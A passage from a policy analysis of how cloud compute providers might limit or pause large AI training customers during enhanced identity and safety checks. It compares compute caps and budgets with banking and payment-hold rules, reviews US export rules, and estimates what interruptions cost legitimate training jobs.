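| Lower rate | Crossing the threshold during the check | Train slowly |
| No new jobs | Another training run | Finish the current run |
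| Running job paused | Further training in that job | Serve users, run other work, copy checkpoints |
| Account suspended | Any use of this provider | Resume elsewhere from checkpoints it has already copied |

A deadline alone is enough if the customer can do little before it. Five more days of service matter little for the company with 38,000 H100s, but in 30 days it would complete a third of its 90-day run.

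The provider can refuse to add capacity during the check without taking away anything the customer already has. This is enough if the customer's current chips would not reach the threshold before the check ends, though the customer could still rent more from another provider.

Refusing new jobs can be difficult because customers often schedule their own work, so the provider may not know when one job ends and another begins. The provider can refuse to start new machines, but the customer can still start new jobs on the machines it already has. The measure works better for short rentals, such as Google Cloud's flex-start machines, because the customer would lose its existing capacity within days. A developer in the middle of one long run would barely notice the restriction, while one that runs hundreds of short experiments would have to stop work.

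Pausing one training job lets the customer keep serving its own users, but the provider has to know which machines the job is using. Heim and colleagues rate cutting off a whole account as highly feasible, and providers already do it routinely. At present, a provider can't act against a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data, so the most severe response is the easiest to carry out. A provider that wants a narrower response could ask the customer to pause the job, then check the load on the machines to confirm that it has stopped.

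A customer that has already copied a checkpoint keeps it whether the provider pauses or suspends service, and a customer with access to its storage could still copy one during a pause. Providers meter the data that leaves their clusters, as Heim and colleagues note, so they could probably detect the transfer of a large model and could limit such transfers until the check ended. Those limits would also stop an innocent customer from moving its work to a provider that would serve it sooner.

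### Calculating a cap

The largest safe daily rate, given earlier for customers who ask for more chips, also shows how far to cut a customer who already has too many. It is (T − C) / L, the compute left below the threshold divided by the number of days the check takes. Suppose a customer with 100,000 H100s has used 8 × 10²⁵ of 10²⁶ FLOP when a 30-day check begins. At 34% utilisation it performs 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, so it would cross the threshold within a week and be 67% over by the end of the check. The cap is

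(10²⁶ − 8 × 10²⁵) / 30 ≈ 6.7 × 10²³ FLOP a day.

The provider would therefore have to cut the customer from 100,000 chips to about 23,000.

The next table shows how many H100s the same customer could keep if the check started at a different point or took a different amount of time.

| Share of threshold already used | 5-day check | 30-day check | 90-day check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | All 100,000 | 57,000 | 19,000 |
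| 80% | All 100,000 | 23,000 | 7,600 |
| 90% | 69,000 | 11,500 | 3,800 |
| 95% | 34,000 | 5,700 | 1,900 |

Cutting a customer from 100,000 chips to 1,900 has almost the same effect as stopping service. A five-day check, by contrast, requires no cut until the customer has used about 85% of the threshold.

The provider limits the number of chips rather than operations, so the cap depends on the utilisation it assumes. If the customer with 23,000 chips achieved 45% utilisation instead of 34%, it would cross the threshold on day 23. Assuming 50% would lower the cap to about 15,600 chips. Only a cap based on peak speed, about 7,800 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, would rule out this error, but it would reduce most customers' chips much further than necessary.

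A provider could limit the total compute instead of the rate. The customer in the example could use up to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP during the check, at any speed. At full speed, this would last almost seven days. If the provider finished the check in five days, the customer would have lost nothing, whereas a rate cap would have taken away three-quarters of its chips from the first day. If the check took all 30 days, the job would be paused for 23 of them.

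Heim and colleagues suggest something close to this, that it could be desirable to pause a run whose total compute exceeds what its current approvals permit. A budget suits a provider that usually finishes the check early. It also needs prompt metering, because at this customer's rate of use, a reading one day late would let the total go 3% over the threshold.

A cap or a budget works only for a limited time. If the provider still hasn't decided by day 30, the compute already used (C) may equal the threshold (T), and the formula then gives a limit of zero. The provider must then either stop the job or let it cross the threshold, so any rule that uses a cap also has to specify what happens when the check is late.

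### What banks may do while they check

Banks have a similar problem when a customer wants to use an account before the bank has verified their identity. Under Recommendation 10 of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, countries may allow this on three conditions. The bank must complete verification as soon as reasonably practicable, manage the risk of money laundering effectively, and need the extra time to avoid interrupting normal business. Under an accompanying note, banks should also control what the customer can do before verification, for example by limiting the number, type or amount of transactions, which is the same sort of measure as a cap on compute.

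The US rule, *Customer identification program requirements for banks* in the eCFR, generally requires a bank to obtain a customer's name, address and identification number before it opens an account. The bank must then verify the customer's identity "within a reasonable time after the account is opened", but the rule gives no number of days. The bank's written procedures must set out the terms on which customers may use the account while it verifies their identity, and when it will close the account if verification fails.

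A compute provider could divide its check in the same way. It would collect ownership records and a description of the project before delivering any chips, and finish verifying them while the job ran. The customer then couldn't delay the check by taking weeks to find the documents.

The bank rule also lets one bank rely on another's identity check if doing so is reasonable and the other bank is regulated and certifies each year that it runs a proper anti-money-laundering programme. A similar arrangement among compute providers could let customers avoid repeating the whole check each time they rent from a new provider.

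The United Kingdom has a stricter timetable for suspicious payments. In most cases the money must reach the recipient's account by the end of the business day after the order, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC opinion*. That left banks little time to investigate when a fraudster had tricked a customer into sending money. The UK government's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* let a bank delay the payment longer to contact the payer or others who can help it decide whether to make the payment. By the original deadline, the bank must have established reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. The delay can be no longer than necessary, and it must end by the close of the fourth business day after the bank received the order. The FCA, the country's financial conduct regulator, says the change took effect on October 30, 2024.

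A bank's hold on a payment is a much better model for the length of a compute hold than for the hold itself. A payment is a single event, so a bank that releases one after four days still delivers exactly what the customer ordered, only later. A training run lasts weeks, and a hold may come in the middle of it, when the chips are costing money and the developer has people waiting for results. A hold is also less urgent because training is gradual. A payment that leaves the bank may be gone for good, whereas one more day of training on 38,000 H100s adds about 1% of the threshold. The delivery of the chips at the start and the copying of the finished model at the end are the events in a training job most like a payment.

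The grounds for acting differ too. A UK bank needs a reason to suspect fraud before it can delay a payment, and the customer it keeps waiting is the likely victim, who usually benefits from the delay if the bank is right. A compute provider starts an enhanced check because the customer is large, which isn't evidence of wrongdoing, and any delay falls on the customer being checked. Under a compute rule with the UK standard, a provider couldn't stop a job just because total compute was approaching 10²⁶ FLOP.

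The rules on opening bank accounts are a closer match, since a bank account, like a cloud account, is a continuing relationship. But a bank that becomes suspicious can freeze the money still in the account, whereas a provider can't undo computation that has already taken place.

### What US compute rules say about unfinished checks

The January 2024 proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security closely followed the bank rule on accounts whose owners the provider could not identify. Under section 7.302, each provider would have written its own procedures for when to refuse an account, what terms would apply to its use during verification (such as "restricted permission or enhanced monitoring"), and when to close it if verification failed. The bank rule's list ends with when to report the customer to the authorities, but the cloud proposal replaced that item with redress for customers whose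 identity the provider could not verify or whose information might have been stolen.

BIS had not decided whether a new customer should get any service before the check was complete. The same section required providers to have procedures for verifying foreign customers before opening an account, which is stricter than the bank rule. But it also provided for terms under which customers could use accounts while verification continued, and BIS asked the public whether it should allow access before a successful check. Those terms would clearly have been useful for existing customers, for example after a change of owner.

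The proposal set no maximum length for verification, so each provider would have chosen its own deadline. Section 7.304 required providers to tell the Commerce Department how many accounts belonged to foreign customers they had not verified. For each account, they had to give the date it opened, a timeline for completing verification, and the date they would withdraw service if the customer remained unverified. They also had to explain how they would stop such customers from opening new accounts. Because the reports were annual, a customer could have opened an account, completed a 90-day training run and left before the department saw the deadline.

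Under BIS's proposed rule, the Commerce Department could have ordered providers to close or impose conditions on the accounts of foreign customers with a record of malicious cyber activity. It would first have had to consider whether the measure, or its timing, would seriously harm legitimate business. The proposal was inconsistent about when providers would have to comply. Its introduction gave 30 days after publication, but section 7.307 didn't require them to act until 180 days after the decision. In 180 days, a customer with 38,000 H100s could perform 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

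All this concerned a customer's identity or past conduct. The proposal had no procedure for slowing or pausing service to a verified customer whose compute use was approaching a threshold.

Under the export rule of November 2026, a new service needs a licence before it starts. But a data centre that was already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold has until February 17, 2027, the end of the 90-day period, to get one or "face future export restrictions", in the words of the Bureau of Industry and Security.

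This amounts to continued service with a deadline. It spares existing tenants a sudden interruption, but 90 days is as long as the example company's whole run. The threatened penalty applies to the data centre's future chip supply, and the phrase leaves unclear what should happen to a tenant's running job on day 91.

The data centre must have obtained the licence by then, not just applied for one, so an operator that applied promptly could still miss the deadline if BIS is slow. Public comments on the rule close on January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster, which leaves BIS only four weeks to change the provision before the 90 days run out. The firm also describes a separate, conditional 30-day allowance for qualifying shipments that were already on their way.

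### Who could order a hold

In 2024 Heim and colleagues found no explicit US authority to require a provider to stop a foreign customer from training a frontier model that someone might later misuse. Existing powers covered foreign customers with a demonstrated pattern of malicious cyber activity, but didn't cover risks from domestic developers. Emergency economic powers let the president restrict dealings with foreigners, but only during a declared national emergency. The Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from companies, a much weaker power than halting a training run.

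Heim and colleagues therefore thought Congress would probably have to legislate. They wanted formal rules on when a developer may use compute at a given scale, official channels between providers and regulators, and a clear division of powers between government and industry. The November 2026 rule has since given BIS a licensing power over one group of customers. To impose a hold on most others, a provider would have to rely on its contract.

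Heim and colleagues encourage providers to add AI safety conditions to their terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a government. These conditions could work well if they stated the threshold, the documents required and the steps the provider would take. A clause that let the provider suspend anyone at its discretion would give it a lot of power over companies that depend on it.

### The case for a hold and the case against

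The main argument for a hold is that a provider can later give an honest customer its chips back, but cannot undo training that takes place without a hold. If service continues and the customer turns out to be using a false name, each further day of computation will have improved a model that the customer can copy. A hold also gives the customer the same reason to answer questions quickly as a customer still waiting for its chips.

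Fairness between customers also supports limiting service during the check. A newcomer that asks for 100,000 chips may have to pass a check before it receives any of them. If a customer that grew to the same size in steps could keep training throughout its own check, developers would have a reason to grow in steps. A requirement to pass a check before crossing the threshold would also have little effect if customers routinely crossed it while waiting for the result.

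However, most customers who trigger a check will probably be legitimate, and a pause would delay their work and cost them money. Suspending a whole account can also hurt people who have nothing to do with the training run, because the customer's products may stop working for everyone who uses them. Like an advance refusal, a hold that applies in only one country gives customers a reason to go elsewhere.

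Some providers also develop AI models that compete with their customers', which gives them a commercial interest in the outcome. Such a provider could delay a rival's training run by processing the paperwork slowly. Heim and colleagues point out that many industries restrict how platform owners may operate on their own platforms, and suggest that similar restrictions could help in cloud computing.

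The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold is also a convenient number, and a model doesn't suddenly become dangerous when its training passes it, so preventing a customer from going slightly over achieves very little. This objection is persuasive when the overshoot would be small. If the company with 38,000 H100s reached the threshold at the start of a five-day check and kept training, it would end about 5.5% over. The objection is much less persuasive for a customer with 100,000 H100s and a 30-day check, who would end 87% over.

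The provider can therefore sensibly base its response on the expected overshoot. It can calculate this in advance from the customer's chips and the likely length of the check, without judging anyone's character. If the overshoot would be small, the provider could let the job continue without adding capacity. If it would be large, a cap or a budget would prevent most of it.

Size alone seems a poor reason to pause or suspend service. Doing so makes more sense when the customer has submitted forged documents or refuses to answer. Heim and colleagues write that a government might want providers to prevent or pause runs that exceed their approvals. They also give two cases that don't depend on how much compute the customer has used: a deployed model is actively causing harm, or the developer is on the Entity List, the US register of organisations subject to special export restrictions.

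### Notice, deadlines and liability

A customer that knows a hold is coming can save a checkpoint and prepare its documents. According to EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time*, the UK payment rule requires a bank to tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything the payer must do to help the bank decide. A provider could give the same information and the date the hold would start, often weeks ahead if a forecast triggered the check. Advance notice would be unwise if the provider had real evidence of deception, because the customer would use the time to copy its model. In that case the provider could impose the hold first and explain it immediately afterwards.

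A deadline should apply to whoever is responsible for the next step. The provider's deadline should count the time it spends reading documents, but not the time it spends waiting for the customer to answer a question. Where a regulator has to approve the customer, the regulator needs its own deadline. Otherwise, the provider could finish in five days and the customer might still wait for months.

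Somebody will eventually miss a deadline. If the customer then passes automatically, a dishonest one will try to make the check as complicated as possible and wait for time to run out. If the customer fails automatically, an overworked regulator can refuse people by doing nothing.

The default could instead depend on who caused the delay. A customer that hadn't supplied its documents would remain on hold. One that had supplied everything could continue with a new compute budget, perhaps another 10% of the threshold, while the provider or regulator finished the check. For the customer with 100,000 H100s, that would last about three and a half days at full speed. This limits the damage from wrongly stopping service or wrongly letting it continue, though the customer still suffers for a delay it didn't cause.

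Heim and colleagues would pair any power to halt training with a process for appealing and for correcting violations. An appeal is useful only if it is quick relative to the length of the booking, because a customer that won after 30 days would already have lost a third of a 90-day reservation. If the provider competes with the customer, someone independent should hear the appeal, and that person may need access to the customer's confidential plans.

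Under all these rules, a provider that pauses a job by mistake could face a claim for breach of contract, while one that lets it continue could face a penalty from the regulator. Legal protection for holds imposed in good faith would remove the first risk and make providers more willing to act. Financial Institutions News' *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024) notes that the UK rule instead makes the payment provider liable for the delay. This gives a bank a reason to decide quickly. A compute rule could protect the provider until the deadline and make it liable for any delay it causes after that.

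## What an interruption costs a legitimate training job

If a provider stops a training job during an enhanced check, the customer's chips sit idle until the check ends, and restarting the job takes more time. Engineers at Meta and at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, have measured restarts in detail because their large jobs often break down several times a day.

### How a large job stops and restarts

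Most large training jobs are synchronous. Each GPU works on its share of a batch of data, then all of them combine their results and update the model before starting the next batch. If one GPU drops out, the others have to wait for it. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, timed the stages of recovery at Meta. Restarting a job after a sudden stop usually goes like this:

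1. The job goes back to its last checkpoint and repeats everything it had done since. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, give 30 minutes as a typical interval between checkpoints, so a stop at a random moment wastes about 15 minutes of work on average.
2. The scheduler finds machines for the job. This took up to five minutes at Meta when the job gave up all its GPUs and asked for them again, and much less when spare machines were waiting.
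3. The GPUs reopen their connections to each other. Meta needed 17 seconds for this with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000, using software it had modified for speed. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case in which it took 1,000 seconds with only 2,048 GPUs.
4. Each machine loads its software, its training data and its part of the checkpoint.
5. The job runs its first step, which can take several minutes because the software compiles code and fetches data in advance. Later steps take about 20 seconds.

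At Meta, the whole recovery took up to 10 minutes with about 100,000 GPUs. In a test by Wan and colleagues, a full restart on 16,384 less powerful GPUs took 768 seconds (about 13 minutes). A restart that kept the same machines and changed only the code took 65 seconds.

An announced pause avoids the first of these losses, because the customer can save a final checkpoint just before stopping. In ByteDance's tests on 16,384 GPUs, saving a checkpoint with a common method held up training for about 13 seconds. Providers already give this kind of notice when a booking runs out. AWS automatically messages customers near the end of a Capacity Block so they can save their work before the machines shut down. *TrainMover* (2024), a system for moving jobs between machines, also distinguishes planned from unexpected interruptions.

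A sudden cutoff can also waste more than 15 minutes of training. ByteDance's newer system saves a checkpoint at every step, but keeps the copies in the memory and on the local disks of the training machines. Backups on other machines protect against a few failures, but if a provider shut down every machine at once, all those copies could be lost and the customer would have to go back to an older checkpoint in remote storage.

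### How often large jobs stop anyway

Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the job stopped 466 times in 54 days, or about once every 2.8 hours. Of those stops, 419 were unexpected, and the rest included maintenance such as firmware updates. The job still spent over 90% of the time on useful training.

Earlier runs fared worse. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that Meta had over 40 interruptions in two weeks while training an older model on 992 GPUs, and that failures wasted 56% of the total time in one run. The table shows how later jobs compare.

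| Job | GPUs | Interruptions | Time spent on useful training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 2024 | 16,384 | 466 in 54 days | Over 90% |
| ByteDance language model, 2025 | 9,600 | 175 in three months | Up to 97% |
| Recurring job at Meta, 2026 | About 32,000 | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 95–97% |
| Meta, every GPU waits for repairs, 2026 | About 100,000 | One every 18 minutes | 44% |
| Meta, unaffected groups keep training, 2026 | About 100,000 | One every 18 minutes | 80% |

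If a job fails every 18 minutes and takes 10 minutes to recover, it trains for only eight of every 18 minutes, or 44% of the time. Meta raised this to 80% by dividing the GPUs into groups that can keep training while another group recovers.

Developers also stop jobs on purpose. Manual restarts to change code or data made up 17.3% of the incidents that Wan and colleagues recorded across ByteDance's training jobs over three months. A customer therefore has little basis for claiming that its job must never stop.

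Llama 3's training lost less than 10% of 54 days, or under 130 hours, so each interruption took less than 17 minutes on average. A 72-hour hold would be much longer. It would also exceed the roughly 65 hours that ByteDance's three-month job lost to all its failures and restarts combined.

### The cost in chip-hours

A rough formula for the cost of a hold is:

cost = chips × price per chip-hour × (hours held + hours of lost work + hours to restart) + reserved time that expires

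The last term covers reserved time beyond the hold. For example, a customer may have booked a second cluster to start when the first job finished, and that booking may run out before the delayed job is ready for it. The brackets already include the hours of the hold, so this term should exclude them.

The right price depends on how the customer bought the chips. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100 at $2.95 an hour on November 28, 2026. In mid-October, the same outlet reported an index of actual transactions at $2.74 and a median advertised price of $3.53. AWS charges far more for its Capacity Blocks, at $5.97 an hour per H100 after an October price update, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, since updated). Before that update, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed $5.19 in US regions.

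A job the size of Llama 3's uses 16,384 H100s. At $2.95 per GPU-hour, they cost about $48,300 an hour, so 72 hours cost $3.48 million, or $2.9 million at the $2.50 rate assumed earlier. The next table adds 15 minutes for the restart and, if the stop was sudden, another 15 for lost work.

| Type of hold | Hours lost | Cost at $2.95 | Cost at $5.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour, announced | 1.25 | $60,000 | $122,000 |
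| One hour, sudden | 1.5 | $72,000 | $147,000 |
| 72 hours, announced | 72.25 | $3.49 million | $7.07 million |
| 72 hours, sudden | 72.5 | $3.50 million | $7.09 million |
| 30 days, announced | 720.25 | $34.8 million | $70.4 million |

Notice saves the customer about $12,000 at the lower price, which is a sixth of the cost of a one-hour hold but a negligible part of the cost of a 72-hour one. A provider that wants to limit the cost to honest customers should therefore put most of its effort into finishing the check quickly. Notice has other benefits, such as letting the customer warn its own users.

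The cost grows with the number of chips. For the example company with 38,000 H100s, at $2.95 per chip per hour, a 72-hour hold would cost about $8.1 million and a 30-day hold about $81 million, a third of what it pays for the whole 90-day run. Newer chips also cost more per hour. EconoTimes put the B200 at $9.52 per hour. At that price, a 72-hour hold on 16,384 of them would cost $11.2 million, though they would also have done more training in that time.

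### Who pays under current terms

Under AWS's standard customer agreement, last updated on June 1, 2026, the customer bears nearly all the cost of an interruption. AWS may suspend an account immediately on giving notice if it reasonably decides the customer's use poses a security risk, could be fraudulent, or could expose AWS or anyone else to liability. It may also suspend customers who seriously breach the agreement or don't pay.

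A suspended customer owes whatever fees AWS bills for the suspension period and gets none of the credits AWS normally gives for poor service. AWS may choose not to charge for the time after a suspension, "unless your account is reinstated". On a plain reading, a customer that passes the check and gets its account back can't count on that waiver. A customer that prepaid for a Capacity Block would already have spent the money.

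Suing for the rest would be difficult because the agreement excludes liability for lost profits and for services being unavailable. It also caps most other claims at what the customer paid for the affected services in the previous 12 months.

A customer's size alone is not a ground for suspension. If a law made providers liable for serving customers who hadn't passed an enhanced check, AWS could probably suspend them under the liability ground. It can also end the agreement immediately to comply with the law or a government request. But a company renting 16,384 GPUs would normally negotiate its own contract and could ask for better terms, such as a pause in fees during any hold or extra time at the end.

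Those terms would move the cost to the provider. If the provider stops charging but keeps the chips free for the customer, it loses the rent. If it rents them to someone else, the customer may have to wait for chips after passing the check. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes such waits while training a family of language models on a shared cluster. Once other users had access to the cluster, every new job had to queue until enough machines were free.

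### A delay before the start compared with a pause in mid-run

The cost of a delay depends much more on whether the customer is already paying for the chips than on whether training has started. Delaying a job before it starts, instead of interrupting it partway through, saves only about half an hour of lost work and reloading.

Suppose a check takes three days and the customer has booked 16,384 H100s. The customer loses no chip-hours if the check finishes before the booking begins, but loses $3.48 million if the check takes up the first three days. A three-day pause in the middle of the run would cost almost exactly the same. An advance check is therefore cheap only if it starts early enough to finish before the booking begins.

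Waiting to buy is also risky because prices can rise and chips can sell out. EconoTimes reported that the price of an H200 rose 14.7% in the last week of November 2026, so a customer who had to wait that week for clearance before signing could have paid more. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, providers had sold out of every type of on-demand GPU in early 2026, and customers who had some were refusing to give them up.

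A customer paused mid-run has already spent money on a model it can't yet use. Halfway through a 54-day run on 16,384 H100s, it would have spent about $31 million at $2.95 per GPU-hour. It can resume elsewhere if it finds a similar cluster and can still reach its checkpoints, but a full suspension may lock it out of them.

### When the booking has a fixed end

Time lost to a hold is hard to replace when the booking ends on a set date. AWS starts shutting down the machines in a Capacity Block at 11:00 UTC on the last day, and customers cannot move or split the booking. Say a start-up has reserved 2,048 H100s for 14 days, the most it could get at AWS without negotiating, and its job needs all 14 days. A three-day hold would leave it with 11 days and cost it about $880,000 in lost compute, at $5.97 per chip-hour.

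The start-up might be able to buy the time back. Since 2024, AWS has let customers extend a Capacity Block when a job takes longer than expected. Presumably this works only if nobody else has booked the machines, and the start-up would have to pay for the extra days. If it couldn't extend, it would be left with a checkpoint of an unfinished model. A fair rule on holds could require providers to add the held time to the end of the booking where they have the capacity, and refund it where they don't.

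### Staff and competitors

The formula leaves out the cost of staff and of reaching the market later. If 100 people who each cost the company $500,000 a year did nothing for three days, that would add about $410,000, roughly an eighth of the cost of the chips. In practice they would do other work, and could use a short pause to prepare changes to the training code. ByteDance's engineers keep changing the code throughout a run, and in two large jobs those changes made training 1.25 and 1.58 times as efficient as at the start.

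The cost of falling behind a competitor is much harder to estimate. A three-day hold might make no difference to a company that plans to release its model months later, after testing. A 30-day hold could let a rival release first and win customers who would be slow to switch back, and the loss could then exceed the cost of the chips. Only the company knows its plans well enough to estimate that loss, and it has an obvious reason to exaggerate when arguing against a hold.

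### Why a job cannot simply shrink under a cap

A cap lets the customer keep some of its chips, which sounds like a much milder interruption than a hold. The difficulty is that developers lay out a large job for a particular number of GPUs. One of the layouts that Wan and colleagues tested used 16,384 of them:

8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384

The model was too big for one GPU, so the engineers split each layer's calculations across eight GPUs and divided the layers into 16 consecutive stages. One complete copy of the model therefore took 8 × 16 = 128 GPUs. The job ran 128 copies at once, each on different data, and combined their updates after every batch.

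This job can shrink only by whole copies. If the provider took back the 128 GPUs that made up one copy, the other 127 copies could in principle continue. But the GPUs came in machines of 16, so the provider would be taking back eight machines, and if it picked them at random they would most likely belong to eight different copies. A cap that took less than 1% of the customer's chips would then stop a sixteenth of its copies.

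Even if the right machines are removed, ordinary training software can't carry on. It needs every participating GPU to be specified at the start, so the job has to stop and restart with a new layout. The batch may also not divide evenly among the remaining copies of the model. This job processed batches of 2,048 examples, 16 for each copy. A cap that removed a quarter of the chips would leave 96 copies with 21⅓ examples each, so the engineers would have to change the batch size or share the work unevenly. If they also changed how they split the model, they would have to rearrange the checkpoint. Wan and colleagues list mistakes in this rearrangement among the causes of jobs that hang.

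Meta's newer system can remove a failed group of GPUs from a job, keep the others training, and bring the group back later. Salpekar and colleagues found no significant harm to the finished model, though they extrapolated this from experiments on 256 GPUs. Each group contains thousands of GPUs, so a cap would still have to fit how the job is divided into groups. They also designed the system for groups that return within minutes, and their tests don't cover a change as large as a 30-day cap that leaves the customer with a quarter of its chips.

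A provider that imposes a cap should therefore give notice and let the customer choose which machines to give up. A compute budget is more practical for a job that can't run on fewer chips, because the job can keep running on all its chips until the budget runs out.

### When providers suspend the wrong customer

Providers have cut off legitimate business customers by mistake. In the best documented recent case, Google Cloud suspended the main account of Railway, a company that runs other people's software, without warning on May 19, 2026. Railway was spending about $2 million a month on Google Cloud, according to The Stack. Railway's own *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) attributes the suspension to an error in an automated action that affected many accounts.

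Google restored Railway's access at 22:29 UTC, 19 minutes after Railway's monitoring had first detected a problem. The outage nevertheless lasted about eight hours. The machines were still off and the disks unreachable, and each part had to recover separately:

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22:10 | Railway's monitoring detects failures |
| 22:29 | Google restores access to the account |
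| 23:54 | All disks are ready, but the network is still down |
| 01:30 | Machines begin to recover |
| 01:38 | The network works again |
| 04:00 | Railway's main services are working |
| 06:14 | Railway moves from repair to monitoring |

Railway accepts part of the blame for the extent of the damage. Its own machines and those it rented from AWS stayed on, but customers' traffic couldn't reach them without a service that Railway hosted at Google.

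The incident report does not estimate the loss. Railway spends $2 million a month on Google Cloud, so eight hours of service costs only about $22,000, but TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026) says Railway has over three million users running about 10 million services and databases on its platform. InfoQ (2026) quotes a Railway customer who made an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud because of the outage. InfoQ also reported that Google had not publicly explained the suspension.

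In 2016, Google locked CareSet out of its cloud services for a day. CareSet complained that Google's message was unclear, but later admitted to Fortune (2016) that its own configuration error had let outsiders misuse some of its sites. On a Google forum, a developer posting as Jack_Ikard described a project that stayed suspended for more than seven days during a security review, after someone else had abused it. One customer's account of a dispute is weak evidence, but this one suggests how long a review can take when the provider has no deadline.

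The longest outage came from an accidental deletion rather than a suspension. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, and its 615,000 members could not log in to their accounts for about two weeks (The Pragmatic Engineer, *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra*, 2024). Google said its staff had left a setting blank, which gave the service a fixed term and caused it to be deleted automatically when the term ended. A hold that expires or escalates automatically could fail the same way, so a person should confirm any step that would destroy a customer's data.

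None of these customers was training a large model or going through an enhanced check. The cases also can't show how often providers make such mistakes, because customers who get their accounts back quickly have little reason to publicise it. But the delay in Railway's case between getting the account back and getting the service back does carry over to training. Restarting a job after a machine fails takes minutes, since the network and storage are still there. If a wrongly suspended job with 16,384 H100s took eight hours to recover, that would cost about $390,000 at $2.95 per GPU-hour, even if the provider admitted its mistake at once.

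### How false alarms add up

One hold costs an honest customer a known amount. To find what a whole scheme costs honest customers, multiply that amount by the number of checks and the share that end in clearance:

total cost = number of holds × share cleared × cost per hold

Suppose providers impose 100 announced holds of 72 hours, each on a job with 16,384 H100s, and 95 of the customers pass. Those 95 lose about $332 million in total, which is about $66 million for each of the five customers who fail and are refused. The table repeats the calculation for other clearance rates and for one-hour pauses.

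| Share cleared | Total cost of 100 holds of 72 hours | Cost per refusal, 72 hours | Cost per refusal, one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $175 million | $3.5 million | $60,000 |
| 90% | $314 million | $31 million | $540,000 |
| 95% | $332 million | $66 million | $1.1 million |
| 99% | $346 million | $346 million | $6.0 million |

If the share of customers cleared rises from 90% to 99%, the total cost rises by only a tenth, but the cost per refusal rises elevenfold. Whether $346 million is too much to pay for a refusal depends on what the refused customer would have done. It would be worth paying to prevent a catastrophe, but not to stop a customer who had only filled in a form badly.

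A provider may correctly identify a company that is about to train a frontier model, check it and find nothing wrong. This isn't a false alarm in the sense used earlier, because the trigger worked, but a hold would still have cost the company $3.5 million. Better predictions of who will train a large model would therefore reduce needless checks, but wouldn't make holds any cheaper for honest frontier developers.

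Lowering the threshold for enhanced checks adds mostly customers who will pass them. Holding their jobs costs less because they use fewer chips. At the American export threshold of about 760 H100s, a 72-hour hold costs about $161,000. Twenty-two such holds would cost as much as one on a job with 16,384 GPUs, and a low threshold could easily produce that many. A small company is also less able to absorb the loss, which is about a tenth of its monthly bill for the chips.
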